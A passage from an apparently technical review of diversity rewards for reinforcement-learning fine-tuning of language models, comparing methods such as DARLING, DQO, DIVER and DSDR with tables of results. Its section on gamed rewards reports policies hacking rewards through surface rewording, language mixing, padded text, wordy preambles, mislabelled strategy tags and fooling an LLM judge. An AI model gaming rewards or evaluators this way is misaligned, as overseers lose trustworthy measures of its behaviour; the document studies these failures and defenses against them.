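The gains are larger for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME. With $k$ up to 256, the new method averaged 0.335, compared with 0.273 after GRPO and 0.302 before training. Its lead over the starting model equals only about two of the 60 problems. On HLE, with the same limit on $k$, the new method and the starting model tied at 0.291.

Hu and colleagues also counted strategies by hand. For 20 difficult AIME problems, they collected human solutions, merged those with the same core idea, and checked which ideas appeared among the correct solutions in 32 samples. The trained Qwen2.5 model covered more ideas than its starting model on 4 problems and equally many on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five human approaches, while the starting model found two. This is unusually direct evidence, but the comparison doesn't include a model trained with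 GRPO. Higher accuracy could also explain some of the difference, because a model that solves a problem more often produces more correct solutions in which a second idea could appear.

Token entropy stayed higher than with GRPO in all three model families tested. This could happen even if the clusters were meaningless, because dividing by cluster size weakens positive advantages in large clusters, and Jin and colleagues found that weakening positive advantages raises entropy on its own. A control with randomly assigned clusters of the same sizes would separate the effect of meaningful clusters from the effect of weaker positive advantages.

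DARLING's gains in mathematics are bigger. To train the classifier, Li and colleagues sampled solutions from eight models and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label pairs of solutions as equivalent or not. They then trained two Qwen3 base models on 10,000 problems and tested them on four competition benchmarks, with 256 samples per problem. Compared with GRPO, DARLING raised average pass@1 by 3.5 points and pass@128 by 7.6 points for the 4-billion-parameter model. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.9 and 10.2 points.

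They also tried replacing the classifier with a simple count of four-word sequences that appear in no other rollout. With this count, the smaller model scored 22.5 percent on pass@1 and 54.5 percent on pass@128, compared with 23.4 and 53.4 percent for GRPO and 26.9 and 61.0 percent for DARLING. The way a reward measures difference therefore matters a great deal, even when the rest of the method stays the same.

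### DARLING on open-ended tasks

Li and colleagues also used DARLING for requests with no checkable answer, such as creative writing. A reward model scored each response's quality, and the classifier learned from human labels which responses are equivalent. They trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts. In the table, "win rate" is the share of comparisons that the model wins on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o judges responses and the scoring corrects for length. "Distinct responses" is the number of meaningfully different answers per prompt on NoveltyBench.

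| Training | 8B, win rate (%) | 8B, distinct responses | 70B, win rate (%) | 70B, distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.9 | 5.28 | 44.6 | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 2.08 | 73.3 | 2.31 |
| GRPO with a reward for unlikely responses | 45.6 | 3.53 | 69.5 | 3.15 |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 5.49 | 80.4 | 4.26 |

GRPO improved quality but reduced the smaller model's variety by more than half. DARLING improved quality further and kept the variety. When a user asked which store to try first for a leather wallet, all four of the 70-billion-parameter model's answers before training were "Amazon". After training with DARLING, its four answers were Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, with different reasons the second time.

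Part of DARLING's improvement in quality comes from dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation, not from rewarding diversity. The GRPO runs in the table keep the division. Without it, GRPO's win rate on the smaller model rose to 52.6 percent, which cuts DARLING's lead from 6.4 points to 2.6. Much more of the gain in variety remains, since GRPO without the division still produced only 2.28 distinct responses. Combining the two changes increased variety further, as DARLING produced 5.49 distinct responses without the division and 3.35 with it.

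One weakness of the variety score is that NoveltyBench uses a classifier to decide which responses are distinct, and Li and colleagues trained their own classifier on the same human-labeled data. The model is therefore partly optimized for the benchmark's definition of difference. Scores also rose on EQ-Bench, a creative-writing benchmark that uses a separate judge, from 659 with GRPO to 905 for the smaller model and from 1,261 to 1,531 for the larger.

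Li and colleagues chose to multiply the quality and diversity scores because adding them requires putting them on a common scale. In a test on the smaller model, adding worked nearly as well, with a win rate of 53.2 percent and 5.23 distinct responses.

### Rewards based on volume

Clustering treats any two solutions as either the same or different. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), which measures similarity by degree instead. DQO scales each response's embedding vector to length 1 and builds a matrix $L$ whose entry $L_{ij}$ is the dot product of vectors $i$ and $j$, a measure of how similar the two responses are. The determinant of $L$ is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span.

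For two responses with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$. It equals 1 if their vectors are at right angles, 0.19 if their similarity is 0.9, and 0 if they are identical. For a larger group, the determinant is 0 if any two responses are identical. The determinant is meant to fix a weakness of average distance, which can be high even when the responses form only two tight, widely separated clusters.

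In a small test, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a model to recommend a city to visit and sampled 100 answers. When trained on reward alone, the model kept recommending the same city. Adding a bonus for average distance produced mostly two cities, and using the determinant instead produced the widest range.

The training objective adds the logarithm of the determinant to the rewards, but the logarithm of a number near zero is a huge negative number. DQO therefore adds the identity matrix $I$ to $L$ before taking the determinant. It also credits each rollout only with what the group would lose without it:

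$$r_i' = r_i + \alpha\log\frac{\det(L+I)}{\det(L_{-i}+I)}$$

Here $L_{-i}$ is the matrix without response $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of diversity.

To relate this to counting clusters, suppose responses in the same cluster have identical vectors and responses in different clusters have vectors at right angles. The determinant of $L+I$ is then the product of $(n+1)$ over all clusters, where $n$ is the size of each cluster, and a rollout in a cluster of size $n$ has the diversity term $\log\frac{n+1}{n}$. The table compares this term with the other scores for a group of eight rollouts.

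| Size of the rollout's cluster | $1/n$ | DQO | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0 |

Under these ideal conditions, DQO's score falls with cluster size almost as $1/n$ does. Real embeddings don't separate strategies this cleanly, so the score also rewards differences in wording and presentation.

DQO skips the third step of the recipe and gives the diversity term to wrong responses too. With a correctness reward of 1 and $\alpha = 1$, an A solution in the worked group would receive 1.18, and a wrong answer unlike the others would receive 0.69. At $\alpha = 2$, the wrong answer would receive slightly more than the A solution (1.39 versus 1.36).

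DQO also had a practical problem with checkable answers. The policy learned to add irrelevant text after a correct answer, which made its responses look diverse, so the main experiments use scores from a reward model, even for mathematics. On GSM8K, DQO scored higher than GRPO on pass@10 (91.2 against 87.9) and about the same on pass@1 (76.3 against 76.8). A method that rewards token-level entropy did better than DQO on both measures, with 92.6 on pass@10 and 77.0 on pass@1. On Dolly, a set of general instructions, DQO had the highest quality of the four methods and the entropy method had the lowest. These results support DQO more as a general-purpose method than as a way to improve mathematical reasoning.

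### Bonuses from the model's own representations

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, compare rollouts by the policy's own hidden states. They average the last layer's hidden states over all the tokens of a rollout and compress the result to 512 numbers, which gives a vector $h_i$. The reward becomes

$$r_i' = r_i + \beta\, h_i^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{j=1}^{G} h_j h_j^{\top}.$$

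The matrix $\Sigma$ records which directions the group's vectors cover. A rollout gets a large bonus if its vector points in a direction that few others share. The formula comes from linear regression, where the same quantity measures how poorly the existing data would predict a new point.

With perfectly separated clusters of unit vectors, the bonus is $1/(n+\lambda)$, which is close to the $1/n$ reward when $\lambda$ is small. But eight real solutions never have identical vectors, and in 512 dimensions even slightly different vectors are usually linearly independent, so if $\lambda$ were close to zero, all eight would count as new directions. $\lambda$ therefore determines how much two solutions must differ to count as different.

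Like DQO, this method rewards wrong rollouts for being unusual. One argument for this is that the policy still gets some incentive to try something else when every rollout in a group is wrong, whereas most methods get no training signal from such a group. The drawback is that the policy can earn part of the bonus without solving anything.

Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared the results with GRPO and with a reward for unlikely answers. On AIME 2024, their model solved as many problems with 80 samples as the GRPO model did with 256. Across AIME, MATH and GSM8K, it needed 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer samples to match GRPO's pass@256. It also avoided the usual drop below the starting model at large $k$. On AIME, however, the reward for unlikely answers did slightly better than their method until $k$ reached 64.

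### Differences in text and equations

DIVER, from Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, uses two cheap measures that require no neural network. Textual diversity is a rollout's average dissimilarity to the others according to BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. Equation diversity is the share of a rollout's formulas that appear in no other rollout. Lee and colleagues, who later re-implemented the method for their own tests, write its reward as a simple bonus for correct rollouts:

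$$r_i' = r_i + \lambda\, r_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is either of the two diversity scores, and $r_i$ is 1 or 0. DIVER also caps the bonus and reduces $\lambda$ as training proceeds, on the assumption that variety is most useful early on.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues derive this bonus from potential-based reward shaping, a technique for adding rewards without changing which policies are best. The technique assigns each state a value, called a potential, and rewards the policy for the change in potential at each step. Over a full response, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only the diversity of the finished text. The researchers conclude that the bonus does not change the set of best policies.

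This guarantee doesn't seem to hold for DIVER. The classical result requires the final potential to be the same however an episode ends. In DIVER, the final potential is the response's diversity score, which differs between responses, so responses still receive an ordinary bonus for being different. Suppose one strategy succeeds 95 percent of the time and earns no bonus, and another succeeds 90 percent of the time and earns a bonus of 0.1 per success. The less reliable strategy then has the higher expected reward, 0.99 compared with 0.95. A reward that left the set of best policies unchanged would not favor an accurate policy with two strategies over an equally accurate policy with one. The same objection applies to *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026), which uses a similar argument and bonus to train robots.

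DIVER's results suggest that the bonus may still be useful. Hu, Zhang and colleagues first sorted GRPO rollouts by diversity and trained separate models on the more and less varied ones. Training on the more varied rollouts gave scores 1.8 points higher on mathematics benchmarks and 2.6 points higher on other subjects. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DIVER and several alternatives, and the table gives the average accuracy for each method.

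| Training | Six mathematics benchmarks (%) | Three other benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with clip-higher | 40.7 | 55.2 |
| Covariance-based entropy control | 41.8 | 56.0 |
| Using pass@k as the reward | 41.5 | 55.3 |
| DIVER, textual diversity | 42.3 | 58.4 |
| DIVER, equation diversity | 43.0 | 56.5 |
| DIVER, both | 43.1 | 58.8 |

DIVER leads entropy control by 1.3 points in mathematics and 2.8 points on other tasks. It also outperformed GRPO with clip-higher by 1.5 to 1.7 points in mathematics on three other models, which makes the small improvement more credible. Its most striking result, a lead of 6.7 points in pass@32 on AIME 2025, corresponds to two problems out of 30. Unlike in Yue and colleagues' experiments, the starting model did not overtake the trained models at large $k$, even with 1,024 samples.

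DIVER also provides the clearest test of the third step of the recipe. When the bonus went to all rollouts, or only to wrong ones, responses became extremely long and accuracy fell sharply. Longer responses have more room to differ, and on a hard problem a different response is easier to produce than a correct one. A length penalty stopped the growth in length, but accuracy remained poor. Restricting the bonus to correct rollouts prevented both problems.

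### Combining solution diversity with token entropy

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *DSDR*, combine a diversity bonus with an entropy bonus. They score each rollout by averaging its embedding distance from the others and its share of unique formulas, then add a small multiple of this score to the reward of correct rollouts. The entropy bonus also applies only to correct rollouts. Its weight on rollout $i$ is

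$$w_i = \frac{e^{\tau d_i}}{\sum_{j\ \text{correct}} e^{\tau d_j}},$$

where $d_i$ is the capped diversity score and $\tau$ controls how strongly the method favors unusual solutions. The idea is to encourage variations on a rare solution more than variations on a common one.

Wan and colleagues point out that the diversity bonus keeps a learning signal in groups where every rollout is correct. The size of this signal is surprising. They multiply the diversity score by 0.001, so in a group with both correct and wrong rollouts the bonus hardly matters. But suppose all eight rollouts are correct, seven have a diversity score of 0.2 and one has a score of 0.6. Their rewards are 1.0002 and 1.0006. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this difference to advantages of −0.38 and +2.65, as large as if seven rollouts had failed and one had succeeded. (Software adds a small constant to the standard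 deviation, which can reduce the effect.)

The bonus can therefore have almost no effect on the update for some groups and completely determine it for others. It also doesn't distinguish meaningful differences from trivial ones. If all eight solutions use the same strategy, the one with the oddest notation may still get a large advantage. Li and colleagues removed the division from DARLING because it amplifies small, noisy differences.

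The next table gives DSDR's average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 samples per problem.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (%) | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.0 | 29.7 | 39.6 |
| DAPO | 22.5 | 32.1 | 40.2 |
| DSDR | 25.6 | 36.8 | 46.8 |
| DSDR without the diversity bonus | – | 31.4 | 43.8 |
| DSDR without the entropy term | – | 34.9 | 41.2 |

The improvements on the two Qwen3 models are among the largest in this literature, but comparing solutions accounts for only part of them. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the diversity bonus alone beat DAPO by only one point, while the entropy term alone beat it by 3.6. On the smaller model, the diversity bonus alone helped more than the entropy term alone. The entropy term is also still sensitive to its coefficient, and training collapsed at values above 0.01.

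The same experiments show how much chance can affect such comparisons when each problem is sampled only once. Without the entropy term, the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was estimated at 32.0 percent from one sample per problem and 41.2 percent from 16.

### Rewarding unlikely correct answers

The simplest way to identify a rare solution is by the probability the policy gave it. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) develops this approach for formal theorem proving, where the program Lean checks every step of a proof.

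He and colleagues start from a calculation about pass@k. Suppose training makes each correct proof 20 percent more likely. If the policy already solves a theorem half the time, pass@512 is practically 100 percent and can't improve. If it solves the theorem once in 512 attempts on average, pass@512 rises from 63 to 70 percent. Better results with many samples must therefore come from making rare correct proofs more likely. But when they compared probabilities before and after GRPO training, the least likely correct proofs in each group had almost never become more likely.

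Their unlikeliness reward ranks the $G$ rollouts from most to least probable and reduces the reward of the probable ones:

$$r_i' = r_i\left(1-0.25\,\frac{G-\text{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

The most likely correct proof receives a reward of about 0.75, the least likely correct proof about 1, and wrong proofs 0. He et al. skip groups whose proofs are all correct or all wrong, so the ranking alone never determines an update.

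They trained a 7-billion-parameter prover on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, and counted how many it solved along the way.

| Training | Updates per batch | KL penalty | Theorems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 |
| GRPO | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 |

The unlikeliness reward also improved the pass rate on held-out theorems when many samples were drawn, but slightly lowered it for one or two samples. However, much of the gain over standard GRPO comes with the stronger KL penalty and the extra update. When those settings are the same in both runs, the reward adds 57 theorems.

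He et al. attribute the benefit of extra updates to clipping. Once the likely proofs reach the clipping limit, further updates can act only on the unlikely ones. In ordinary mathematics, Jin et al. found that more updates per batch lowered pass@64, so the benefit may not carry over.

A text's probability also does not reliably show how rare its strategy is. An ordinary solution becomes less likely if it is oddly worded or longer, because each additional uncertain token lowers its probability. When Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues applied a likelihood-based reward of this kind to GSM8K, 86 percent of four-word sequences in the model's responses were distinct, compared with 32 percent for GRPO and 42 percent for DQO. But the model's pass@10 was 80.4, lower than GRPO's 87.9.

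## How diversity rewards are gamed or reward the wrong thing

A policy can earn most diversity rewards without learning a second way to solve a problem. Duan and Thomson (2026), in *ROAM-GRPO*, point to two earlier methods where this seems to have happened. Upskill gives the policy a hidden label and rewards output that makes the label identifiable. Ideally the policy learns a different skill for each label, but it can also make the labels recognizable through phrasing and formatting, or at worst through gibberish. DRA-GRPO favors solutions whose embeddings differ from those of the rest of the group. Its published examples use the same method and differ mostly in voice, such as thinking out loud versus working cautiously step by step.

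### Rewards for varied text and equations

Lee and colleagues tested whether diversity rewards preserve strategies. They trained two Qwen2.5 base models on the MATH training set for 100 steps, using plain GRPO, DQO (which rewards spread-out embeddings) or DIVER (which rewards unusual correct solutions). They tested DIVER's text and equation measures separately.

To count strategies, they started with 150 problems that have at least three known strategies and drew 64 solutions per problem. They kept only the problems on which every version of the smaller model produced at least 16 correct solutions. GPT-5.2 then grouped the correct solutions by strategy. In the table, "strategies" is the expected number of different strategies among 16 correct solutions, and the pass rates are percentages on OlympiadBench.

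| Training | 3B, pass@1 | 3B, pass@32 | 3B, strategies | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@32 | 7B, strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.2 | 60.3 | 2.302 | 19.1 | 66.5 | 1.956 |
| GRPO | 27.8 | 64.4 | 1.786 | 37.1 | 71.7 | 1.761 |
| DQO | 26.5 | 63.9 | 1.853 | 31.9 | 66.2 | 1.508 |
| DIVER, text | 28.2 | 65.9 | 1.519 | 38.4 | 72.2 | 1.524 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3 | 66.7 | 1.884 | 39.4 | 71.1 | 1.573 |

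All six runs with a diversity reward ended with fewer strategies than the starting model, and four of the six ended with fewer than plain GRPO. The other two, both on the smaller model, beat GRPO by no more than the variation between random seeds. When Lee and colleagues repeated the 3B runs with three seeds, GRPO averaged 1.71 strategies, DQO 1.69, and DIVER 1.61 with text and 1.75 with equations. The standard deviations were between 0.09 and 0.14, so the methods overlap, but all are far below the starting model. The 7B results come from single runs, and the gaps between GRPO and the other methods are only about twice those standard deviations. There is therefore strong evidence that these rewards failed to preserve strategies, but weaker evidence that they lost more strategies than GRPO alone.

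A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also found a clear loss on the smaller model, from 2.13 strategies before training to between 1.71 and 1.79 after each of the four methods. But DIVER with equations kept the most strategies of the four by GPT-5.2's count and the fewest by Claude's.

Longer training didn't help. After 200 steps, GRPO and DIVER with text were both down to 1.45 strategies. DQO had 1.59, but its pass@1 was 25.9 percent, compared with 31.4 percent for GRPO. It had gained almost nothing from the extra 100 steps.

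DIVER did keep the quantities it was rewarding high. To find out what kind of variety the text reward had produced, Lee and colleagues split the average distance between solutions into two parts:

$$D = \alpha\, d_{\text{same}} + (1-\alpha)\, d_{\text{different}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of pairs that use the same strategy, $d_{\text{same}}$ is the average distance within those pairs, and $d_{\text{different}}$ is the average distance within the rest. $D$ can rise if either distance rises or if more pairs use different strategies. Between steps 25 and 100, 80.6 percent of the increase in $D$ came from greater distance between solutions that shared a strategy.

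That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If 80 percent of pairs share a strategy and rewording pushes all pairs apart equally, 80 percent of the increase will come from same-strategy pairs. Each set of 16 solutions contained fewer than two strategies on average, so most pairs probably did share one. The corresponding analysis of equations avoids this problem by comparing sets of four solutions with a fixed mix of strategies. It shows that DIVER taught the policy to write the same solution with different equations, because equation diversity rose sharply in sets that used one strategy throughout but changed little in sets with two solutions from each of two strategies.

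Diversity rewards can also seriously reduce accuracy. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* reran several of them on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. Average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks was 20.9 percent before training and 24.8 percent after GRPO. It was 16.4 percent with the reward for unlikely answers, 14.7 with DQO and 5.3 with R1-Zero-Div, and pass@8 fell below the starting model's with all three. The harm evidently depends on the model, since R1-Zero-Div reached 38.5 percent on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, slightly better than GRPO. The paper tested these methods as competitors to its own, and other settings might have avoided the damage.

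### Using a judge's groups as the reward

If rewards for surface variation produce surface variation, the obvious remedy is to reward strategies directly. Lee and colleagues tried this on the 3-billion-parameter model by replacing DIVER's diversity score with one based on a judge's groups. Because GPT-5.2 would have been too expensive to run throughout training, they used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. The judge grouped the correct rollouts for each problem, and each rollout received a bonus that depended on the size $n$ of its group. They tried three formulas:

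$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{1+\alpha}{n+\alpha}} \ \text{ with } \alpha = 2, \qquad \frac1n$$

A rollout alone in its group gets 1 under all three formulas. In a group of four, each rollout gets 0.5, 0.71 or 0.25, respectively. The second formula reduces the value least because eight rollouts are a small sample for judging that a strategy is rare.

| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@32 (%) | Strategies, GPT-5.2 (held out) | Strategies, Qwen3.5 (used in training) |
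|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.2 | 60.3 | 2.302 | 2.031 |
| GRPO | 27.8 | 64.4 | 1.786 | 1.702 |
| $1/\sqrt n$ | 29.7 | 65.0 | 1.426 | 1.657 |
| Smoothed $1/\sqrt n$ | 29.4 | 64.3 | 1.499 | 1.786 |
| $1/n$ | 29.5 | 66.2 | 1.492 | 1.708 |

The held-out judge counted fewer strategies after training with each of the three rewards than after training with GRPO, which had no diversity reward. With $1/\sqrt n$, its count fell 38 percent from the starting model, while the training judge's count fell 18 percent.

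GPT-5.2 found more strategies than Qwen3.5 in the starting model and the GRPO model, but Qwen3.5 found more in all three models trained on its verdicts. With $1/\sqrt n$, this reversal happened within the first few steps. If GPT-5.2 simply drew finer distinctions, it should have kept finding more strategies. Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to produce differences that Qwen3.5 accepts as new strategies and GPT-5.2 doesn't.

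Training would push in that direction because changing the presentation can raise the bonus. Suppose eight correct rollouts all use the same strategy. Under $1/\sqrt n$, each gets a bonus of 0.35. If a change of presentation leads the judge to split them into two groups of four, each gets 0.5, the same as if half of them had used a second strategy. A second strategy also has to reach the right answer, and for a small model it is probably harder to learn than a new way of laying out the first. The judge may classify most of the policy's ordinary solutions correctly, but training reinforces the ones it misclassifies.

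A similar reversal occurred between two judges that had no part in training. GPT-5.2 counted more strategies than Claude in the starting model (2.30 versus 2.13), but fewer in the model trained with DIVER's text reward (1.52 versus 1.76). Judges' counts can apparently diverge on a policy with a lot of surface variation even when neither judge was used to reward it, so some of the gap between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 could have the same cause. Qwen3.5's count also ended close to its count for GRPO, between 0.05 below and 0.08 above. Learned preferences are still the most likely explanation for the gap, but the safest conclusion is that none of the formulas clearly preserved more strategies than GRPO, whichever judge did the counting.

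This did not show in the benchmark scores. Pass@1 nearly doubled from the starting model and was higher than GRPO's in all three runs. Pass@32 also rose, and was higher than GRPO's in two of the three. The $1/\sqrt n$ run had the highest pass@1 but the fewest strategies by the held-out count. As with plain GRPO, better accuracy doesn't prove that training has produced more strategies.

### Why Uniqueness-Aware RL seems to disagree

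Hu and colleagues used a judge's groupings in much the same way, yet their trained model covered more human solution ideas than the starting model on 4 of 20 AIME problems, and no fewer on the rest. On one combinatorics problem, it found three of the four ideas, while the starting model found one.

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Lee and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
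|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen2.5 base model, 3B | Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned model, 7B |
| Judge used in training | Qwen3.5, 35B | Qwen2.5, 72B |
| Rollouts the judge groups | Correct ones | All eight |
| Formula | $1/\sqrt n$, a smoothed version, $1/n$ | $1/n^{\alpha}$ |
| Where it enters | Added to the reward | Multiplies the advantage |
| Who counted strategies | GPT-5.2 | People |
| Test problems | MATH problems with several strategies | 20 difficult AIME problems |
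| Solutions counted | 16 correct ones | All correct ones among 32 attempts |
| Compared with | Starting model and GRPO | Starting model |

The formula is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since $1/n$ failed in one experiment and is a special case of the formula in the other. Where the formula is applied could matter more. If all eight rollouts are correct and the judge mistakenly puts one in its own group, the mistake has no effect under Uniqueness-Aware RL, because every advantage is zero. If a bonus is added to the reward instead, the same mistake can determine the whole update, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies even a tiny bonus, as it does in DSDR.

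Uniqueness-Aware RL is less exposed to such mistakes, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that misgrouped solutions can still distort its reward. In the earlier example with five A solutions and one B solution, the judge could mistake one of the A solutions for a unique one because it uses different notation, which would raise that solution's advantage from 0.115 to 0.577. A larger policy may learn a real second strategy more easily, and a larger judge may be harder to fool, but neither experiment varied the size of the policy or the judge.

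Higher accuracy could also explain the improvement Hu and colleagues found, because of how they counted strategies. Suppose a model uses a second strategy in 5 percent of its correct solutions. If it answers correctly 10 percent of the time, the strategy has a 15 percent chance of appearing at least once in 32 attempts. If its accuracy rises to 40 percent, the chance is 48 percent, although its mix of strategies hasn't changed. Lee and colleagues avoided this effect by comparing equal numbers of correct solutions, but that limited them to problems their small model could solve fairly often. Their results therefore don't cover hard problems, where Hu and colleagues found the improvement.

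The two results can therefore both be right. Lee and colleagues show that rewarding a judge's groups doesn't automatically preserve strategies, but they leave open whether it can. Hu and colleagues show that a model trained this way can produce more human ideas than it did before. They don't show that it produces more than a GRPO model would, or that the diversity reward caused the increase. Settling this would require comparing their 7-billion-parameter model with a GRPO-trained copy and counting the ideas in equal numbers of correct solutions.

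*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) reports a third result, which has a different weakness because the same 4-billion-parameter judge both supplied the reward and measured the diversity. The reward applies to sets of $n$ rollouts and multiplies the share that are correct by the number of strategy groups divided by $n$. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with this reward, the number of groups among correct rollouts rose steadily. With a bonus for individual rollouts it stayed flat, and with GRPO it began to fall after about 200 steps. But these counts could include differences that only this judge detects. Orney and colleagues warn that policies may exploit such judges.

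Their other evidence doesn't depend on the judge. Pass@k improved more with additional samples than under GRPO, and solutions to the same problem diverged at earlier tokens. These signs are encouraging, but pass@k doesn't count strategies, and solutions can diverge early just because they open with different words.

### Defenses and how well they work

**Quality thresholds.** The most common defense is to give diversity credit only to responses that are good enough. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tests this on open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer. Its method trains one model to respond under six numbered roles ("You are role 1", and so on) and rewards each response for its distance from the most similar of the other five. A separate reward model scores quality, and a response earns diversity credit only if its score reaches a threshold calculated from the scores of five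 responses the original model wrote to the same prompt.

In the table, accuracy is the average over seven general benchmarks, and diversity is the average embedding distance between open-ended answers.

| Reward | Accuracy, ordinary prompt (%) | Accuracy, numbered roles (%) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 63.2 | 61.8 | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 61.1 | 10.7 | 0.993 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 1 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 0.204 |
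| Quality plus diversity, weight 10 | 64.5 | 5.7 | 0.976 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 100 | 61.6 | 5.4 | 0.970 |
| Threshold, weight 100 | 73.2 | 71.6 | 0.257 |

A heavily weighted diversity reward without a threshold produced extremely varied answers that were almost always wrong. Runs with a threshold and the same weight had the best accuracy in the comparison and a much smaller increase in diversity. The full method's extra penalties may account for some of the difference, because the runs without a threshold used a plain sum of quality and diversity.

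On problems with checkable answers, the checker already provides a threshold for the diversity bonus. But it can't distinguish a new strategy from a rewording when both reach the right answer. In all of Lee and colleagues' DIVER and judge-reward runs, only correct rollouts received the bonus, and the models still lost strategies.

Orney and colleagues reject a strict threshold for a different reason. They argue that a promising strategy may fail the first few times a policy tries it, and should still get some encouragement. But their reward can favor a wrong rollout over correct ones. Suppose seven correct rollouts share a strategy, the judge puts one wrong rollout in its own group, and every possible set of four is scored. A set without the wrong rollout scores $1 \times 1/4 = 0.25$, and a set with it scores $3/4 \times 2/4 = 0.375$. The wrong rollout's advantage is +0.063 and each correct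 rollout's is −0.009, so training reinforces the wrong answer and slightly discourages the right ones. Their pass@k results suggest that this need not ruin a policy, perhaps because a set with no correct rollouts scores zero. The policy still has an incentive to produce wrong answers that the judge considers unusual.

**Penalties for known tricks.** *Forty Shades of Blue* also penalizes responses that run past 512 tokens, switch languages or mention their role number. It reports that without the language penalty, quality sometimes fell because the policy mixed languages, which made its responses look diverse. However, its ablations don't include a run without this penalty. The model GLM-4-9B switched languages so often that it needed a much heavier penalty.

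GLM-4-9B then learned to exploit the reward in another way. The reward model scored wordy answers higher, so the policy began adding preambles such as "As a model", and its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.1 to 2.7. Deleting the preambles raised the score to 3.3, recovering less than half of the loss. The policy had exploited the quality score, on which the threshold depends. Penalties can also address a symptom without fixing its cause, as DIVER's length penalty did in runs that rewarded wrong answers.

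*LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* has the policy declare its strategy in a tag before it writes a program. Since rare strategies earn a larger bonus, the policy could write "heuristic search" in the tag and then write a program that calls an exact solver. Simple rules therefore check the tag against the program before the policy receives any diversity credit. This works well for optimization problems, where the choice of strategy is visible in the code. Fixed rules would have much more difficulty distinguishing a proof by symmetry from a proof by coordinates.

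**Held-out judges.** A judge that plays no part in training can reveal gaming, though it can't prevent it. It also costs little compared with a judge that runs at every training step. Lee and colleagues spent about $7 per policy to have GPT-5.2 group up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems. Judges differ, so it helps to check them against people. Fu and colleagues, whose entropy-based method kept more strategies than GRPO, had two annotators label 600 pairs of solutions. On a separate set of pairs, their automatic procedure found 84 percent of those that shared a strategy, and it was right about 88 percent of the pairs it labeled as sharing one. They also had reviewers check the reasoning without knowing which model had written it. About 93 percent of correct answers from both models had sound reasoning, so the additional strategies did not come from sloppier solutions.

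Duan and Thomson's method has passed a test of this kind. When a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model already solves a problem reliably, they prompt it for a different method and train it directly on a solution that a 9-billion-parameter judge accepts as both sound and distinct. A different judge, Claude Opus 5.5, then counted the methods among correct solutions and found 0.25 more per problem than with GRPO on difficult MATH problems. It found 0.10 more on the harder Omni-MATH set, where they tested a version that switched to their training method partway through. The MATH result is more impressive because the model produced fewer correct solutions in which a second method could appear. This lower accuracy is also the main drawback, with pass@1 on MATH at 55.5 percent at step 6,000, compared with 69.7 percent for GRPO.

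## When a diversity reward is needed, and what can replace it

Preserving several strategies is only useful if it leads to better answers. Lee and colleagues tested whether it does without training any models. They took MATH problems with several solution plans that a 4-billion-parameter model could carry out, and prompted three models to solve each problem using each plan. They then assembled sets of 4, 8 or 16 solutions that covered one, two or four plans. They picked the plans at random, so the average quality of a single solution was the same in every set. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with sets of 16, under three ways of choosing the final answer. The scoring model is a separate network that rates every step of a solution.

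| Model | Plans covered | Majority vote | Scoring model picks | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | 58.1 | 67.0 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4 | 64.9 | 72.7 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 45.0 | 46.5 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 57.4 | 54.9 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 65.2 | 72.6 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 71.6 | 78.8 | 89.2 |

Covering four plans helped in every case. With majority voting, four solutions from four plans scored slightly higher than 16 solutions from one plan on two of the three models (45.6 versus 45.0 percent for Llama, and 66.0 versus 65.2 percent for GPT-4o-mini).

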